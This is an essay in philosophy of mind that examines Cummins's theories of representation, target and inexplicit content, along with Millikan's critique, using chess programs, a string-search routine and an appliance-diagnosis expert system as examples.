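In 1996 Cummins approached the subject through error. He had come to think that theories of representation went wrong because they used content alone to explain both what a representation stands for and when it is mistaken. Cummins (1992), in *Conceptual role semantics and the explanatory role of content*, had already separated the problem of representation from the problem of targets and the problem of the truth conditions of attitudes. A representation's target is whatever it is being used to represent on a given occasion. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental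 Content*, someone sees a crumpled newspaper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. The representation is a state of her brain, its content is a cat, and its target is the newspaper.

Cummins also changed his account of what gives a representation its content. In *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes* (1996), he held that a representation represents whatever it is isomorphic to. The matrix POS represents a chess position because its cells correspond to the squares of the board, its letters to the pieces, and relations such as being in the same row to relations on the board. Heather Johnson (2002), who develops a similar theory in the dissertation *Structural Semantics*, finds that his positive account of representation changed very little between the 1989 and 1996 books. But it changed considerably in how it treated the processes that use a data structure. In the 1989 account,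 the structure's content depended on those processes, so a bug elsewhere in a bridge program could stop the structure from representing a hand. In the 1996 account, content depended on the structure itself, and a bug could only cause the program to use it wrongly.

The chess machine from that book shows how content and target come apart. It is playing the endgame recorded in POS, with the lone king at (1,7) and its own king at (3,7). Its look-ahead routine considers a series of three moves, which Cummins called M. The lone king steps into the corner at (1,8), the machine's king moves to (4,6), and the lone king steps out to (2,8). To evaluate M, the routine needs a matrix with the entries

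POS(2,8) = k, POS(2,6) = B, POS(3,5) = KN, POS(4,6) = K.

In Cummins's version, the routine builds a matrix that represents a position other than the one after M, in which the game has ended in stalemate. It therefore treats M as leading to stalemate and rejects the king move. The error is the mismatch between the target, which was the position after M, and the content, which was the stalemate.

A representation can also describe the actual board perfectly and still be an error. Suppose a programming slip leaves an unaltered copy of the current position in the variable POSITION_AFTER_M. The matrix has the lone king at (1,7), where an observer would see it. It represents the same position whichever variable it is bound to. It would be correct if it were bound to CURRENT_POSITION, but because it is bound to POSITION_AFTER_M it is an error, and the machine will plan as if the three moves had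 changed nothing.

Cummins called a mechanism whose function is to represent a certain thing an intender. Whatever binds matrices to CURRENT_POSITION is an intender, and its target is whatever the current position is at the time. The machine need not have intentions in the ordinary sense. The program's design assumes that looking up the variable amounts to looking up the current position. A representation cannot determine its own target. Cummins considered a representation with the content "The Eiffel Tower is my target". When someone reads that sentence, her language system produces a representation with that content, but its target is the meaning of the sentence, because the language system's function is to represent the meanings of sentences.

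Targets also explain why error is different from falsehood. Cummins imagined a student who has learned two facts about reading. Letters are easier to recognize in words than alone, and this is also true of a larger class of strings that includes pronounceable non-words. The student remembers only the first fact. When a multiple-choice question asks for the best description of the effect, she picks the statement about words. The statement is true, but her answer is wrong because it isn't the best description. Conversely, someone who assumes a falsehood to refute it needs to represent that falsehood, and representing a truth in its place would be an error.

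### A belief as a representation applied to a target

When an intender tokens a representation, Cummins called the result an application of the representation to the target. Its content is that the target is as the representation represents it. He wrote this as

application content = f(represented content, target).

Let R be the matrix for the machine's current position, P. When the machine binds R to CURRENT_POSITION, the application has the content that the current position is P, which is true. When it binds R to POSITION_AFTER_M, the application has the content that the position after M is P, which is false. R itself represents only an arrangement of pieces, so it has neither content, and the machine may contain no data structure that represents either.

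In the 1996 account, an attitude is an application with a certain cognitive role. An application functions as a belief if the machine uses it as a premise in working out its move and is ready to withdraw it when it conflicts with other information. This role serves the same function as Schiffer's belief box, but Cummins thought it belongs to the application. A system can withdraw the claim that the current position is P, but it makes no sense to withdraw R, which the machine may need again a moment later for another purpose.

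So part of a belief's content comes from how the system uses a representation. Cummins gave the example of someone who hears a bell. Her auditory system binds a representation of a bell to a variable for the current sound, which produces a belief that the current sound is a bell. The representation contributes the content "bell", while the rest, that this is what she is hearing now, comes from the variable's function in her auditory system, and she does not have to represent it.

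Two beliefs can have the same content but be put together in opposite ways. Suppose one intender has the function of representing what is in the basket, and it tokens a representation of the cat. Another has the function of representing where the cat is, and it tokens a representation of the basket. Both produce the belief that the cat is in the basket. If the cat is actually on the sofa and the basket is empty, the first intender should have represented an empty basket and the second the sofa. So a psychologist who knows only what someone believes cannot tell which representations that person has. Cummins also applied this to lasting beliefs. In principle, a system could believe that Socrates was a Greek philosopher by binding representations of being Greek and being a philosopher to a variable for the properties of Socrates. He did not suggest that people have such a variable built in,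 and said that nobody yet knew which intenders people have.

Cummins took these examples to refute the representational theory of intentionality, which he now called the representational theory of attitude content. The theory lets one infer that a system contains a representation that p if it believes that p. The chess machine may have the belief without the representation, so the inference is invalid. He also complained that the theory cannot account for error, since it does not distinguish the content of a representation from the content of the belief.

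The second complaint is less convincing than the first. A defender can say that a belief is in error when it is false, and that the student in the examination also falsely believes that the statement about words is the best answer. Cummins would reply that this second belief itself applies a representation to a target, the best answer to the question. That describes the belief well, but the defender can still recognize error. She has to find it in a belief about the question, whereas Cummins can find it in the use of a single representation.

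The first complaint depends on what counts as the representation. The inheritance theory would escape it if the variable were part of the representation, so that R in CURRENT_POSITION was one representation and R in POSITION_AFTER_M another. Cummins explained that the machine can keep track of R's target because each variable is a storage location, and the program treats whatever is in CURRENT_POSITION as representing the current position. A defender can ask why the location should not count as a symbol, like the label on a drawer. The best reason not to count it is that the location has no content apart from the way the program uses it. But the same was true of the matrix in the 1989 account, and Cummins called the matrix a representation.

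### Millikan on isomorphism and use

In 1984, the philosopher Ruth Garrett Millikan had proposed a theory of content built on similar ideas. According to her theory, a representation has the content it does because evolution or learning designed one part of a system to produce it and another part, the consumer, to use it. She reviewed Cummins's 1996 book for a journal soon after it appeared, and the review is online as *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes* (Millikan 2021). She thought that much of Cummins's account matched her own in different words. Where they differed, she thought that he had gone wrong by ignoring how the consumer reads a representation.

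Millikan's main objection concerns isomorphism. Mathematicians call two structures isomorphic only after specifying which objects and relations belong to each. A physical thing such as a paper map has indefinitely many parts and relations between them, and nothing about it specifies which ones count. Cummins said that a given map either is or is not isomorphic to Chicago, or more strictly to something like its streets or the elevations of its districts. Millikan replied that this is not settled until someone provides a rule for projecting the map onto the city.

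In the usual reading of the matrix R, for example, POS(1,7) = k puts the lone king on a certain square. If someone numbered the rows from the opposite side of the board, R would represent a different position. If they could also pair cells with squares in any order and choose what the letters mean, R could represent any position with four pieces. Cummins's theory implies that applying R to the current position is correct if R represents that position. Millikan asked what determines whether R represents the position if the way the machine is designed to read R is irrelevant. She also found it odd that, on his theory, an application could be correct even if using it made the system break down, for example because a good map was upside down for its user.

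This objection is serious, and it resembles the problem of direct interpretation. In 1989 Cummins could not say which interpretations of a machine's processes were legitimate. Locating content in the structure of a representation leaves that problem unsolved. It also makes the problem harder, because the processes that operate on a matrix help narrow down how to read it, and an account based on structure alone cannot use them. Johnson calls the general difficulty the uniqueness problem and judges it the most important one Cummins left unsolved. Johnson's own theory replaces isomorphism with homomorphism, a looser structural match that need not be one to one, but it faces the same problem.

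Millikan proposed that a representation has content only as part of a scheme that a system is designed to use. For example, when a bee rotates its dance by 20 degrees, the direction it indicates for the nectar changes by the same amount, and this holds for every possible dance. The match is between the whole range of possible dances and the whole range of possible directions, so a single dance may have very little structure of its own. She added that sentences then count as isomorphic to what they represent, because replacing "John" with "June" in "John loves Jane" changes only who does the loving. Cummins had denied that isomorphism, on the ground that sentences have their meanings by convention.

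Millikan's account also affects the argument about beliefs. No part of the bee's dance varies with the nectar, the hive or the sun, yet the dance is about all of them. Millikan held that the features that stay the same in every dance also help to represent, and that even a representation's location can. If R's location in the machine's memory helps to represent that this is the current position, then the belief's content is in the representation after all, provided that the representation includes where it is stored. But this would not restore the theory that Cummins attacked, which lets the same representation move from the belief box to the desire box without a change of content. Millikan thought that content depends so thoroughly on context that nobody should expect it to stay the same after such a move.

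Millikan and Cummins also disagreed about whether content or attitude comes first. For Cummins, an application has its content before it takes on the role of a belief or a desire. For Millikan, a representation that states a fact and one that gives an instruction get their contents in different ways, and what they have in common is abstracted from their roles. Cummins's order makes it easier to explain how someone can want something to happen and later believe that it has. Millikan complained that he never explained why the role that makes an application a belief should be irrelevant to its target, when both are parts of its function.

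### Content that a system cannot use

Cummins later gave a different reason for not tying content to use. In *Representation and Unexploited Content*, Cummins, Blackmon, Byrd and colleagues (2006) introduced the term "unexploited content" for content that a representation has but that the system containing it cannot currently use. They argued that representational theories in cognitive science need this notion and cannot get it from teleosemantics, the family of theories, including Millikan's, that explain content by biological or similar functions.

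In the chess machine, R shows where the bishop and the lone king are, which settles whether they stand on squares of the same colour. Suppose that no routine in the program compares the colours of squares. The machine cannot use this information, although a programmer could read it off the matrix. If she adds a suitable routine, the machine can use the information at once, without any change to R or the way the program builds it. It is natural to say that the new routine extracts information that R already represented. A theory that makes content depend on what the system is designed to do with R would imply that R acquired this content when she installed the routine, which would make it harder to explain why the routine worked.

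A supporter of teleosemantics could answer that R previously had only a structure from which the colours could be worked out, which is less than representing them. The answer has some force, because almost any object has structure that some device could exploit. We can work out past rainfall from the width of a tree's rings, but few people would say that the tree represents the weather to itself.

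The example also suggests a compromise with Millikan. The machine's existing routines treat k as a king and the cells as squares in a definite order, and this use of R excludes the perverse readings. Once the routines have fixed the reading, the structure of R determines much that no routine has yet used, such as the colours of the squares. On this view, use determines which scheme applies, but content can go beyond the particular uses that a system makes of each representation.

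Unexploited content is in one way the opposite of the inexplicit content that Cummins described in 1986. R represents the colours of the squares, but that content makes no difference to how the machine plays. Inexplicit content is not in any of a system's representations, yet it can help explain what the system does.

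## Four ways structure carries content that nothing represents

In 1989 Cummins named four things that can give a system inexplicit content: the state of control, the domain it operates in, the form of its representations, and the medium they are made of. He gave only a short example of each. In every example the system contains some representations, but none of them has the inexplicit content. The cases differ in what supplies that content, and therefore in what would destroy it.

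### The state of control

In *Interpretational Semantics*, Cummins pictured a program as a flow chart with a box for each step and causal arrows between the boxes. A machine executing the program is always at one of these boxes, and that box is, in effect, its state of control. Because only certain arrows lead to a given box, the machine's position can carry a good deal of information about what happened earlier.

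In 1986 Cummins imagined a system that diagnoses faults in electrical circuits and checks any capacitors only after verifying the power supply. Suppose it is executing the instruction CHECK THE CAPACITORS. Cummins held that the system has the information that the power supply is working, since otherwise it could not have reached this instruction. Yet the instruction mentions only capacitors, and there may be no token in memory with the content that the power supply is working. The machine must have registered something about the supply when it tested it, perhaps a voltage, but it need not have kept the result. Someone who writes the routine for capacitors can assume a working supply. Programmers rely on such facts all the time, and Cummins thought that almost every computer program contains information of this kind.

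A small change can destroy this content. Suppose another engineer adds a menu that lets a technician go straight to the capacitor check. The instruction is unchanged, but the machine can now reach it without testing the power supply, so executing it no longer shows that the supply works. A routine written for a working supply may then misdiagnose a supply fault as a capacitor fault. The engineer could make the new route include the power-supply test, or she could have the machine store the test result for the routine to look up. In the second case, the program would contain a data structure with the content that the power supply is working, so the content would be explicit.

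Cummins's example from 1989 is the search routine of a word processor. It compares the current character with the second character of the target word only if the previous character matched the first. Suppose that the target is "cat" and that the routine has three steps:

1. Read a character. If it is "c", go to step 2. Otherwise, repeat step 1.
2. Read a character. If it is "a", go to step 3. Otherwise, go back to step 1.
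3. Read a character. If it is "t", report a match. Otherwise, go back to step 1.

If the text consists of the word "copycat", the search goes as follows:

| Character read | Current step | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | 1 | c | match, go to step 2 |
| o | 2 | a | no match, go to step 1 |
| p | 1 | c | no match, repeat step 1 |
| y | 1 | c | no match, repeat step 1 |
| c | 1 | c | match, go to step 2 |
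| a | 2 | a | match, go to step 3 |
| t | 3 | t | match, report "cat" |

The routine never has to hold more than one character at a time. When it reads the "a", the "c" before it may already be gone from memory, and no data structure records that the previous character was a "c". But the routine is at step 2, and it can only get there by reading a "c" at step 1. If it had read the same "a" at step 1, as it would in "bat", it would have stayed at step 1.

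Most computers do represent which step they are on, in a register that holds the address of the next instruction. But that address stands for a place in the program, not for anything about the letter "c". A different search routine could represent the missing fact, that the first letter has matched. A programmer who wanted one routine for all target words might use a variable, MATCHED, for the number of letters matched so far. When MATCHED is 1, it is natural to say that it represents this fact. The two routines could find the same words in the same texts, so an engineer would have to look inside them to learn which one tokened this information.

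In *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, the computer scientist Robert Floyd (1967) gave a systematic way to write down what a state of control carries. He attached a proposition to each connection in the flow of control, to hold whenever the program takes that connection. In the search routine, the arrow from step 1 to step 2 would get the proposition that the last character was "c", and the arrow from step 2 to step 3 the proposition that the last two were "c" and "a". Floyd wanted a rigorous standard for proofs about programs, including proofs of correctness, so the propositions could not be chosen arbitrarily. He required of every command that if the proposition on the arrow into it is true, the proposition on the arrow by which the program leaves it must also be true. The propositions appear in the proof, but the machine running the search does not need to store them.

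Floyd was writing about proof rather than the mind, but his method helps with Cummins's examples because it limits what anyone may claim to find in the flow of control. It also exposes a mistake in the three steps above. Returning from step 2 to step 1 is safe only if the character just read cannot begin "cat", and that character may be a "c". If the text contains the misprint "ccat", the routine matches the first "c", finds that the second is not an "a", returns to step 1 and compares the "a" with "c", so it misses the word. The false assumption lies in the route between the instructions rather than in any instruction. To correct it, a programmer would have to add an arrow that keeps the machine at step 2 whenever it reads another "c" there, and one that sends it from step 3 to step 2 when it reads a "c".

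### The domain

The search routine would carry the same information about the previous character in any document, but in other cases the content depends on where a system operates. Cummins claimed in 1986 that nearly all the information people attribute to a system lies partly in its surroundings. His example was a set of directions from someone's house to his own. The directions are a program that the visitor executes by following them. Given the terrain, the directions carry the information that Cummins lives in a certain place. But they need not contain a statement of the form "Cummins lives at location L", and the visitor need not construct one on the way.

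Cummins called it seriously mistaken to think that she could work out the location from the directions together with the position of her own house. He could give her perfectly precise directions using only left and right turns and numbers of intersections and houses. If he also gave her such directions from her house to Paul's, she could not tell from the two sets even whether he and Paul lived in the same place.

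A simple street plan shows why. Suppose that the visitor sets out from her house heading north, with these directions:

- To Cummins: take the first left, then the second right, and stop at the next corner.
- To Paul: take the second left, and stop at the second corner.

If the streets form a regular grid, both routes end at the corner two blocks north and two blocks west of her starting point. Now suppose a short dead-end lane also opens on the right-hand side of the first westward street, before the first crossing. The lane counts as the first right, so the visitor on her way to Cummins now turns north one block too early and stops one block east of Paul's corner. The directions and the starting point are the same in both towns, but the two men live at the same corner in only one of them. So the visitor can't work out whether they live at the same corner from the directions and the starting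 point alone. She has to follow the routes, either in the streets or on a sufficiently detailed map. As Cummins put it, the information is as much in the map or the geography as in the program.

The geography determines where the route ends, but not that it is supposed to end at Cummins's house. The directions are about his house because he gave them to the visitor so that she could get there. In the terms of his 1996 book, the location of his house is their target. The directions can therefore be wrong, even though they consist entirely of instructions, which are neither true nor false. Cummins said that a visitor who ended up at the bus depot would have every right to complain that he had given her the wrong information.

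In the 1989 version, Cummins added a landmark that could move. The visitor must turn left down the alley with the blue Chevy van parked in it. Cummins knows that she will come after five and that the van is always there by then, so he relies on it as he relies on a barn elsewhere in the directions to stay where it is. If she comes at three instead and the van is gone, she may drive past the alley and find that the rest of the directions no longer apply. If a blue van is parked in another alley, she may turn there and arrive confidently at the wrong house. Her directions are the same as they would have been after five, but they no longer lead to Cummins.

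In the 1986 version, which also used parked cars, such failures happen only occasionally. Most of the neighbours are home by half past six and park in front of their houses, and the visitor seldom leaves before seven, so she usually gets to Cummins's house. Sometimes she ends up at the bus depot, the deli or somewhere else.

Cummins could give his visitor the name of the alley in case the van is gone. The directions would then contain more of the information, but they would still depend on the domain, because the alley must have a sign with that name. Even a full street address works only in a town whose streets and houses have the expected names and numbers.

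### The form of representations

The third kind of content depends on how a system writes down what it represents. Cummins illustrated it with the multiplication of 22 by 64. At school, most people learn to do this by adding partial products:

```
      22
    × 64
    ----
      88
     132
    ----
    1408
```

The first row is 22 × 4 = 88. The second row is 22 × 6 = 132, written one column further to the left, so it counts as 1320. Adding the columns gives 88 + 1320 = 1408.

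The method works because 64 is 6 × 10 + 4, so that

22 × 64 = 10 × (22 × 6) + 22 × 4.

The shift multiplies the number by 10. In decimal notation, each column is worth ten times the column to its right. The numeral 132 stands for 1 × 100 + 3 × 10 + 2 × 1. If every digit moves one column to the left, it stands for 1 × 1000 + 3 × 100 + 2 × 10, which is ten times as much. The same is true of any numeral, because the shift multiplies the value of each digit by 10.

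The digits and their positions are written on the page, but the principle that shifting a row one place left multiplies it by ten is not. A child who has learned only to start the second row one place further left can get every answer right without knowing why, because the decimal notation itself makes the shift multiply by ten. If she did the same with base-8 numerals, whose columns are worth 1, 8, 64 and so on, and used base-8 multiplication tables, the shift would multiply by eight.

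Cummins contrasted this with XXII times LXIV. He said that the two expressions have the same meaning, but that the Roman numerals lack the information the school method uses. Moving XXII to the left does not make it stand for 220. Position matters somewhat in Roman numerals, since IV is four and VI is six, but they have no columns with fixed values.

One can still multiply Roman numerals, one symbol or pair of symbols at a time. XXII times L is MC, XXII times X is CCXX, and XXII times IV is LXXXVIII. These add up to MCDVIII, or 1408. But one has to know separately that X times L is D and that I times V is V. In decimal notation, 10 × 50 = 500 and 1 × 5 = 5 both depend on the fact that one times five is five, and the columns show the difference in size. A person or program using Roman numerals therefore needs a larger table of products, which explicitly represents some of the content that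 the columns carry in decimal notation.

Cummins connected the example with what artificial intelligence researchers call the problem of knowledge representation, the problem of finding a form that allows more efficient or more psychologically realistic algorithms. A program could also multiply 22 by 64 by starting from 0 and adding 22 sixty-four times. It would get the right answer without using the meaning of a shift, even though that information would be just as available in its numerals. The school method needs only four products of single digits and one addition of two rows. The form of the numerals makes this shortcut possible, but the program must also contain a procedure that uses it.

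In a note later added to the 1986 paper, Cummins went further and credited Kant with the insight that representing something in a different form always changes what one represents. This does not fit well with his claim that the two multiplications have the same meaning. If changing 22 to XXII changed what the numeral represents, then the value of a column might be part of what "22" represents, and so would not be inexplicit. The 1989 claim seems better for this example. Both numerals represent the same number, and 1408 is the right answer to both problems. The decimal form adds information about what a certain operation on the numerals will do.

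### The medium of representations

The partial-products method works equally well in ink, in chalk or in a computer's memory, because only the arrangement of the digits matters. In Cummins's fourth case, the material matters too. He printed two figures and asked whether they were the same. If each were on a transparency, he said, one could lay one over the other and rotate it to see whether they matched. This test depends on the sheets being transparent, so that both figures are visible at once, and rigid in the plane of the figures.

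Suppose each figure consists of three dots. On the first sheet, the dots are 3, 4 and 5 centimetres apart. When someone turns the sheet, all three dots move together and the distances stay the same. She doesn't have to measure the distances or even know them. If she can place each dot exactly over a dot of the second figure, the second figure must have the same distances. The dots are tokened on the sheets, but no mark on either sheet has the content that the distances remain constant while the sheet turns. Cummins held that the rigidity of the medium carries this information.

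Comparing the sheet with a program that does the same job using coordinates shows what rigidity contributes. The program stores the first figure as the points (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 4). A quarter turn to the left takes any point (x, y) to (−y, x), so the program replaces the three points with (0, 0), (0, 3) and (−4, 0). The distances are still 3, 4 and 5, but only because the programmer chose a rule that preserves distances and applied it to every point. If a bug left the second point at (3, 0), the three points would lie in a straight line, with the outer two 7 units apart. Nothing about the stored numbers prevents this error, but a stiff sheet does, because all its dots must turn together.

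If the sheets could stretch, a person comparing the figures would have the same difficulty as the programmer. She could pull the triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5 centimetres until it fitted one with three sides of 4 centimetres, so a match would no longer show that the figures were the same. She would need to record the original distances and check the record whenever she moved a sheet. A record of the distance between every pair of dots would contain three numbers for three dots and 45 for ten. Or she could print a grid of known spacing on each sheet and use it to correct for the stretching. Either way, she would have to represent what the stiff sheets carried without representing it.

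Stiffness in the plane does not guarantee a correct comparison, because she could turn one of the sheets over and make a figure match its mirror image. Cummins's procedure avoids this by allowing her only to rotate the sheets. To prevent other people from making the mistake, she could write "this side up" in a corner, which would again be an explicit representation.

In his chapter on similarity theories, Cummins presented the medium mainly as a limitation. A clay statue can have the same shape and size as a bronze one, but not the same melting temperature, and he argued that a brain can share even fewer properties with the things people think about. The transparencies show how a medium can also help. To be useful, they only have to behave in the right way when someone moves them, and they need not be made of the same material as anything they depict.

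Form and medium often work together. The form of a slide rule lets it multiply by adding lengths, because its scales are logarithmic and equal distances along them correspond to equal ratios between numbers. The medium matters too, because the lengths add up correctly only if the rods keep their length as they slide. A rubber slide rule would have the same numbers in the same order, but its answers would depend on how the user stretched it.

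### The queen, by two routes

In 1986 Cummins used the state of control and the domain to explain how CHESS could bring its queen out early without constructing the goal of doing so. For control, he first asked how a programmer might use the flow of control to keep the queen at home. One way, though he admitted it would be a very bad way to build a chess system, is to consider the pieces in order of rating, lowest first. The machine considers a higher-rated piece only if it finds no acceptable move with a lower-rated one. It might seem that the queen will then move only when it has to.

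Suppose, however, that the programmer designed the move-evaluation routine mainly for the middle game and endgame, and made it reward aggressive moves. Few aggressive moves are available early in the game, so few moves score well. In the opening, the machine will then often run through the other pieces and reach the queen.

An artificially simple scoring rule shows how this could happen. CHESS is White, and each side has moved the pawn in front of its king two squares forward. The score of a move is the number of enemy pieces and pawns that the moved piece would attack from its new square, and a move is acceptable if it scores at least 2. For White's second move, the best scores are these:

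| Piece, in order of consideration | Best score | Acceptable move? |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn | 1 | no |
| Knight | 1 | no |
| Bishop | 1 | no |
| Rook | no legal move | no |
| Queen | 3 | yes |

The queen scores 3 by moving to the edge of the board, where it attacks three of Black's pawns. Black can protect the centre pawn with a knight and then attack the queen with a pawn, forcing it to move again. The rival designer had noticed this weakness.

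CHESS tokens the position and the scores, but it doesn't token the goal of deploying the queen or any statement about what to do early in the game. The order of consideration and the standard for accepting moves together produce the habit. If the programmer lowered the standard to 1, the machine would accept a pawn move and the queen would stay where it is. According to Cummins, passing control to the queen's moves amounts to assuming that the other moves are not aggressive enough, and CHESS makes this assumption much too early. He thought this version came close to Dennett's description, because the system does decide, early in the game, that only a queen move will do.

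In the domain version, CHESS makes no such decision in general. Its tactics for gaining early control of the centre of the board aren't very good, and most good opponents can frustrate them. Really good opponents can exploit this to draw out the queen, because moving it has become the only way for CHESS to protect its knights. The opponents' play corresponds to the geography in the directions example. It changes from game to game, but good opponents tend to respond to the same tactics in similar ways, much as the neighbours tend to park in the same places every evening. Against opponents who ignored the knights, the same program might leave its queen where it was.

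Cummins thought it would be misleading to say of this version that "it thinks it should get its queen out early." Neither the programmer nor the machine thinks this, either in general or at the moment of the move. The programmer may not even have noticed the habit, which is an unintended result of factors in the program unrelated to the queen and queen-related factors in the opponent's play. If anyone has the goal of bringing out the queen, it is the opponent. Cummins still insisted that the flaw is in the program, in the same way that the location of his house is in the directions "Two lefts, a right, opposite the blue Chevy station wagon."

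The comparison is good in one respect, since both the flaw and the location depend on how a fixed program interacts with its surroundings. But Cummins chose his directions because he knew the streets and wanted the visitor to arrive, whereas nobody chose the tactics because they would bring out the queen. The control version differs from the fault-finder in the same way, since the engineer deliberately put the power-supply test first. These differences affect whether the word "content" fits every case, but not the explanation of how CHESS plays.

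The two explanations differ in practice even if the programs play identically against strong opponents. A programmer could tell the programs apart by having each play someone who never threatens its knights. The first would still tend to bring out its queen, because its other pieces would still fall short of the required score, while the second would have no threatened knights to protect. The programs also need different repairs. For the first, the programmer should change the scoring in the opening or the order in which the machine considers its pieces. For the second, she would have to improve its tactics in the centre, because CHESS would just lose its knights if it were instructed to keep its queen at home.

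### The lists of 1986 and 1989

The queen is the main example in the 1986 paper, but Cummins did not use it to illustrate the four kinds in 1989. The 1986 paper lists three kinds of inexplicit information: information implicit in control, information implicit in the domain, and information that a system has because it executes a rule without representing it. In 1989 Cummins kept the first two, added form and medium, and left out executed rules. He said he was sure the 1989 examples did not exhaust the cases, so the omission is no evidence that he had changed his mind about executed rules.

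Other cases are easy to find. Suppose a travel agent's program searches a list of direct flights, finds none from Leeds to Lima, and offers the customer a connection. No entry in the list has the content that there is no direct flight, but the program treats the lack of an entry as if it had that content. This is reasonable as long as the airlines have entered all their flights. The case depends partly on the domain, because an airline might forget to enter a flight, and partly on the form of the list, which has entries only for flights that exist. It suggests that Cummins's kinds can overlap and are better understood as places to look for content than as a strict classification.

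The additions of 1989 also challenge a generalization from the earlier paper. In 1986 Cummins had concluded that explaining something by any of his three kinds of inexplicit information always means explaining it by rules that the system executes. Inexplicit information, he wrote, is a matter of the system's program and its environment. This fits the fault-finder and the directions. It fits the school multiplication method fairly well, because writing the second row one column to the left is a rule that the pupil executes, although the rule gives the right answer only with numerals of a suitable form. It does not fit the transparencies, because the person who compares the figures follows a rule for rotating the sheets, but no instruction makes the sheets rigid. One could count the sheets as part of her environment, but that would not work for a system with a rigid medium inside it. The structure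 that carries content in the 1989 book therefore includes the physical properties of the representations as well as the program that operates on them.

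## Rules a system stores and rules it executes

Cummins revived an old dispute in artificial intelligence to introduce executed rules, the kind of inexplicit information he left out in 1989. Researchers had argued over whether to give a system its knowledge as a set of statements or as procedures that apply it. They ended up using whichever was convenient for the job, and in a well-known 1976 article Drew McDermott told his colleagues never to discuss the matter again. Cummins thought they had overlooked a difference in what the resulting systems know.

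### The novice, the expert and the plug

Cummins's example is FIXIT, an imaginary expert system that diagnoses faults in appliances. An expert system is a program meant to match a human expert in a narrow field. Programmers write such systems as sets of productions, which are rules of the form "if C, then A". When something in working memory matches the condition C, the system performs the action A. In the simplest case the productions have no fixed order, so what happens next depends only on which conditions match and, when several match at once, on a routine that chooses among them.

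Cummins compared a production that FIXIT would probably have with a belief that most people have:

(R) If the appliance doesn't start, find out whether it is plugged in.

(B) If the appliance isn't plugged in, it won't start.

When a novice's toaster stays cold, she wants it to work, remembers (B), works out that the toaster must be plugged in to start, and makes it her subgoal to find out whether it is. An expert just checks the plug. The novice is using what researchers call means-ends analysis, which is reasoning from a goal to the steps it requires. A system needs some capacity for this reasoning if it has only (B), but not if it has (R).

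Cummins therefore expected a system that relies on (B) to be slower and to make different kinds of errors. The novice may forget (B), or remember it but fail to see what follows from it, and start taking the toaster apart while its plug lies on the counter. The expert's typical mistake would be to look for a plug on a battery-powered torch, because (R) specifies what to do but not why.

Cummins argued, against the received view, that the novice and the expert know different things, because a system with (R) knows what to do and a system with (B) has to figure it out. On the received view, they have the same knowledge in different forms, one declarative and one procedural, and the difference in form explains the difference in performance.

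He seems right about this, because (B) supports conclusions that (R) does not. Someone about to clean a blender's blades can infer from (B) that the blender won't start if she unplugs it. She could not infer this from (R), which applies only to appliances that have already failed to start. A human expert presumably also knows (B) but doesn't need it for routine repairs, so her speed isn't evidence that she has lost the belief. The contrast is clearer in a program, which may contain one rule without the other.

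### The same rule in memory and in the program

A system can also have (R) itself in either of two ways. FIXIT may hold (R) in its memory as a rule that it can look up, or (R) may be an instruction in the program that FIXIT executes. With (B), this makes three possible versions of FIXIT:

| What FIXIT has | What FIXIT does when the toaster won't start |
|---|---|
| (B) in memory | infers that the toaster must be plugged in to start, and forms the subgoal of checking the plug |
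| (R) in memory | finds a stored rule whose condition fits, and carries out the action it specifies |
| (R) as an instruction | checks the plug |

A customer might notice no difference between the versions that have (R). But if (R) is in memory, other parts of FIXIT can use it too. One routine could display it when the customer asks why FIXIT asked about the plug. Another could compare it with the repair records and delete it if the plug is hardly ever at fault. If (R) is only an instruction, these routines have nothing to display or delete. Cummins remarked that writers on expert systems mostly ignored the distinction, because it mattered only to those who wanted a system to alter its own productions, which requires the productions to be stored rules.

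An executed rule can still leave explicit traces. As written, (R) would keep matching, because a toaster with a broken element still doesn't start after FIXIT has checked the plug. Cummins suggested a version that applies only if the plug has not yet been checked, and that has the system write PLUG CHECKED in its memory. FIXIT then tokens the fact that it has checked the plug, but not the rule that made it check.

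A stored rule, like the rules on Fodor's blackboard, has no effect until some instruction passes control to it. Cummins acknowledged that programmers find this obvious, but it is a problem for any account that puts all of a system's knowledge in its data structures. Two machines could hold the same data and behave differently because they execute different instructions, and a complete list of that data would not explain the difference.

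Cummins accused cognitive scientists of a fixation on "knowledge representation". In his view, their basic explanations appeal to executed rules, because only these turn what a system knows into behaviour. Executed rules also produce the system's representations. CHESS, for example, represents the current position only because it executes an instruction to do so. A program that models human thinking is therefore a theory about the rules people execute, and Cummins thought psychologists who write such programs are largely specifying inexplicit information, whether or not they realize it.

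### What it would take to believe the rule

Cummins held that a system knows or believes something only if it contains a representation of it, can use that representation as a premise when it reasons, and can assess it against evidence. He called these "the salient necessary conditions", but he did not claim that they are jointly sufficient. The second condition resembles Stich's observation that beliefs combine freely with other beliefs.

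These conditions are moderate by the standards of the time. De Sousa (1991), in *Does the Eye Know Calculus?*, described a puzzling range of opinion about representation. Some researchers in artificial intelligence were willing to say that thermostats have very simple beliefs, while the philosopher John Searle denied that any computer could ever have genuine intentional representation. Cummins's conditions exclude an ordinary thermostat, which cannot reason from its temperature reading or weigh it against other evidence, but they do not exclude computers in general.

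To apply the conditions to rules, Cummins imagined another version of CHESS. In the versions described so far, the early queen moves were a side effect that nobody intended. This time, the programmer believes in early queen moves and has written an instruction to that effect:

IF IT IS EARLY IN THE GAME THEN DEPLOY THE QUEEN.

CHESS does represent where the pieces stand and that the game has just begun, and it uses these representations roughly as people use beliefs. For example, it can use the position of an enemy knight to work out that a square is unsafe. Cummins thought that such representations could also be assessed against evidence if CHESS was a learner. This condition leaves it unclear whether a machine that never learns has beliefs even about the board.

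The queen rule does not meet any of the conditions, because CHESS executes it without tokening it. If CHESS loses fifty games in which opponents chase its queen, a programmer who reads the results may change her mind about early queen moves. CHESS contains no claim about early queen moves that the results could count against, and it will bring out its queen again in the next game. It also cannot reason from the rule to predict that an opponent with the same program will bring her queen out too. CHESS has a disposition to bring out its queen early, and Cummins compared it to a rubber band, which represents the rule IF PULLED THEN STRETCH only in a degenerate sense.

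Many people reply that CHESS has procedural knowledge of the rule. Cummins admitted that ordinary usage partly supports them, since we say that people know how to do things even when they have no explicit rules for doing them. But we don't say that a rubber band knows how to stretch. He preferred to reserve the term "procedural knowledge" for cases such as FIXIT with (R) in its memory. This commits him to the surprising conclusion that a production system can be good at playing chess or diagnosing faults without knowing the sorts of things that chess players and repairers typically know. If a programmer turns a piece of knowledge into an instruction, the system does not have that knowledge, even though the programmer does.

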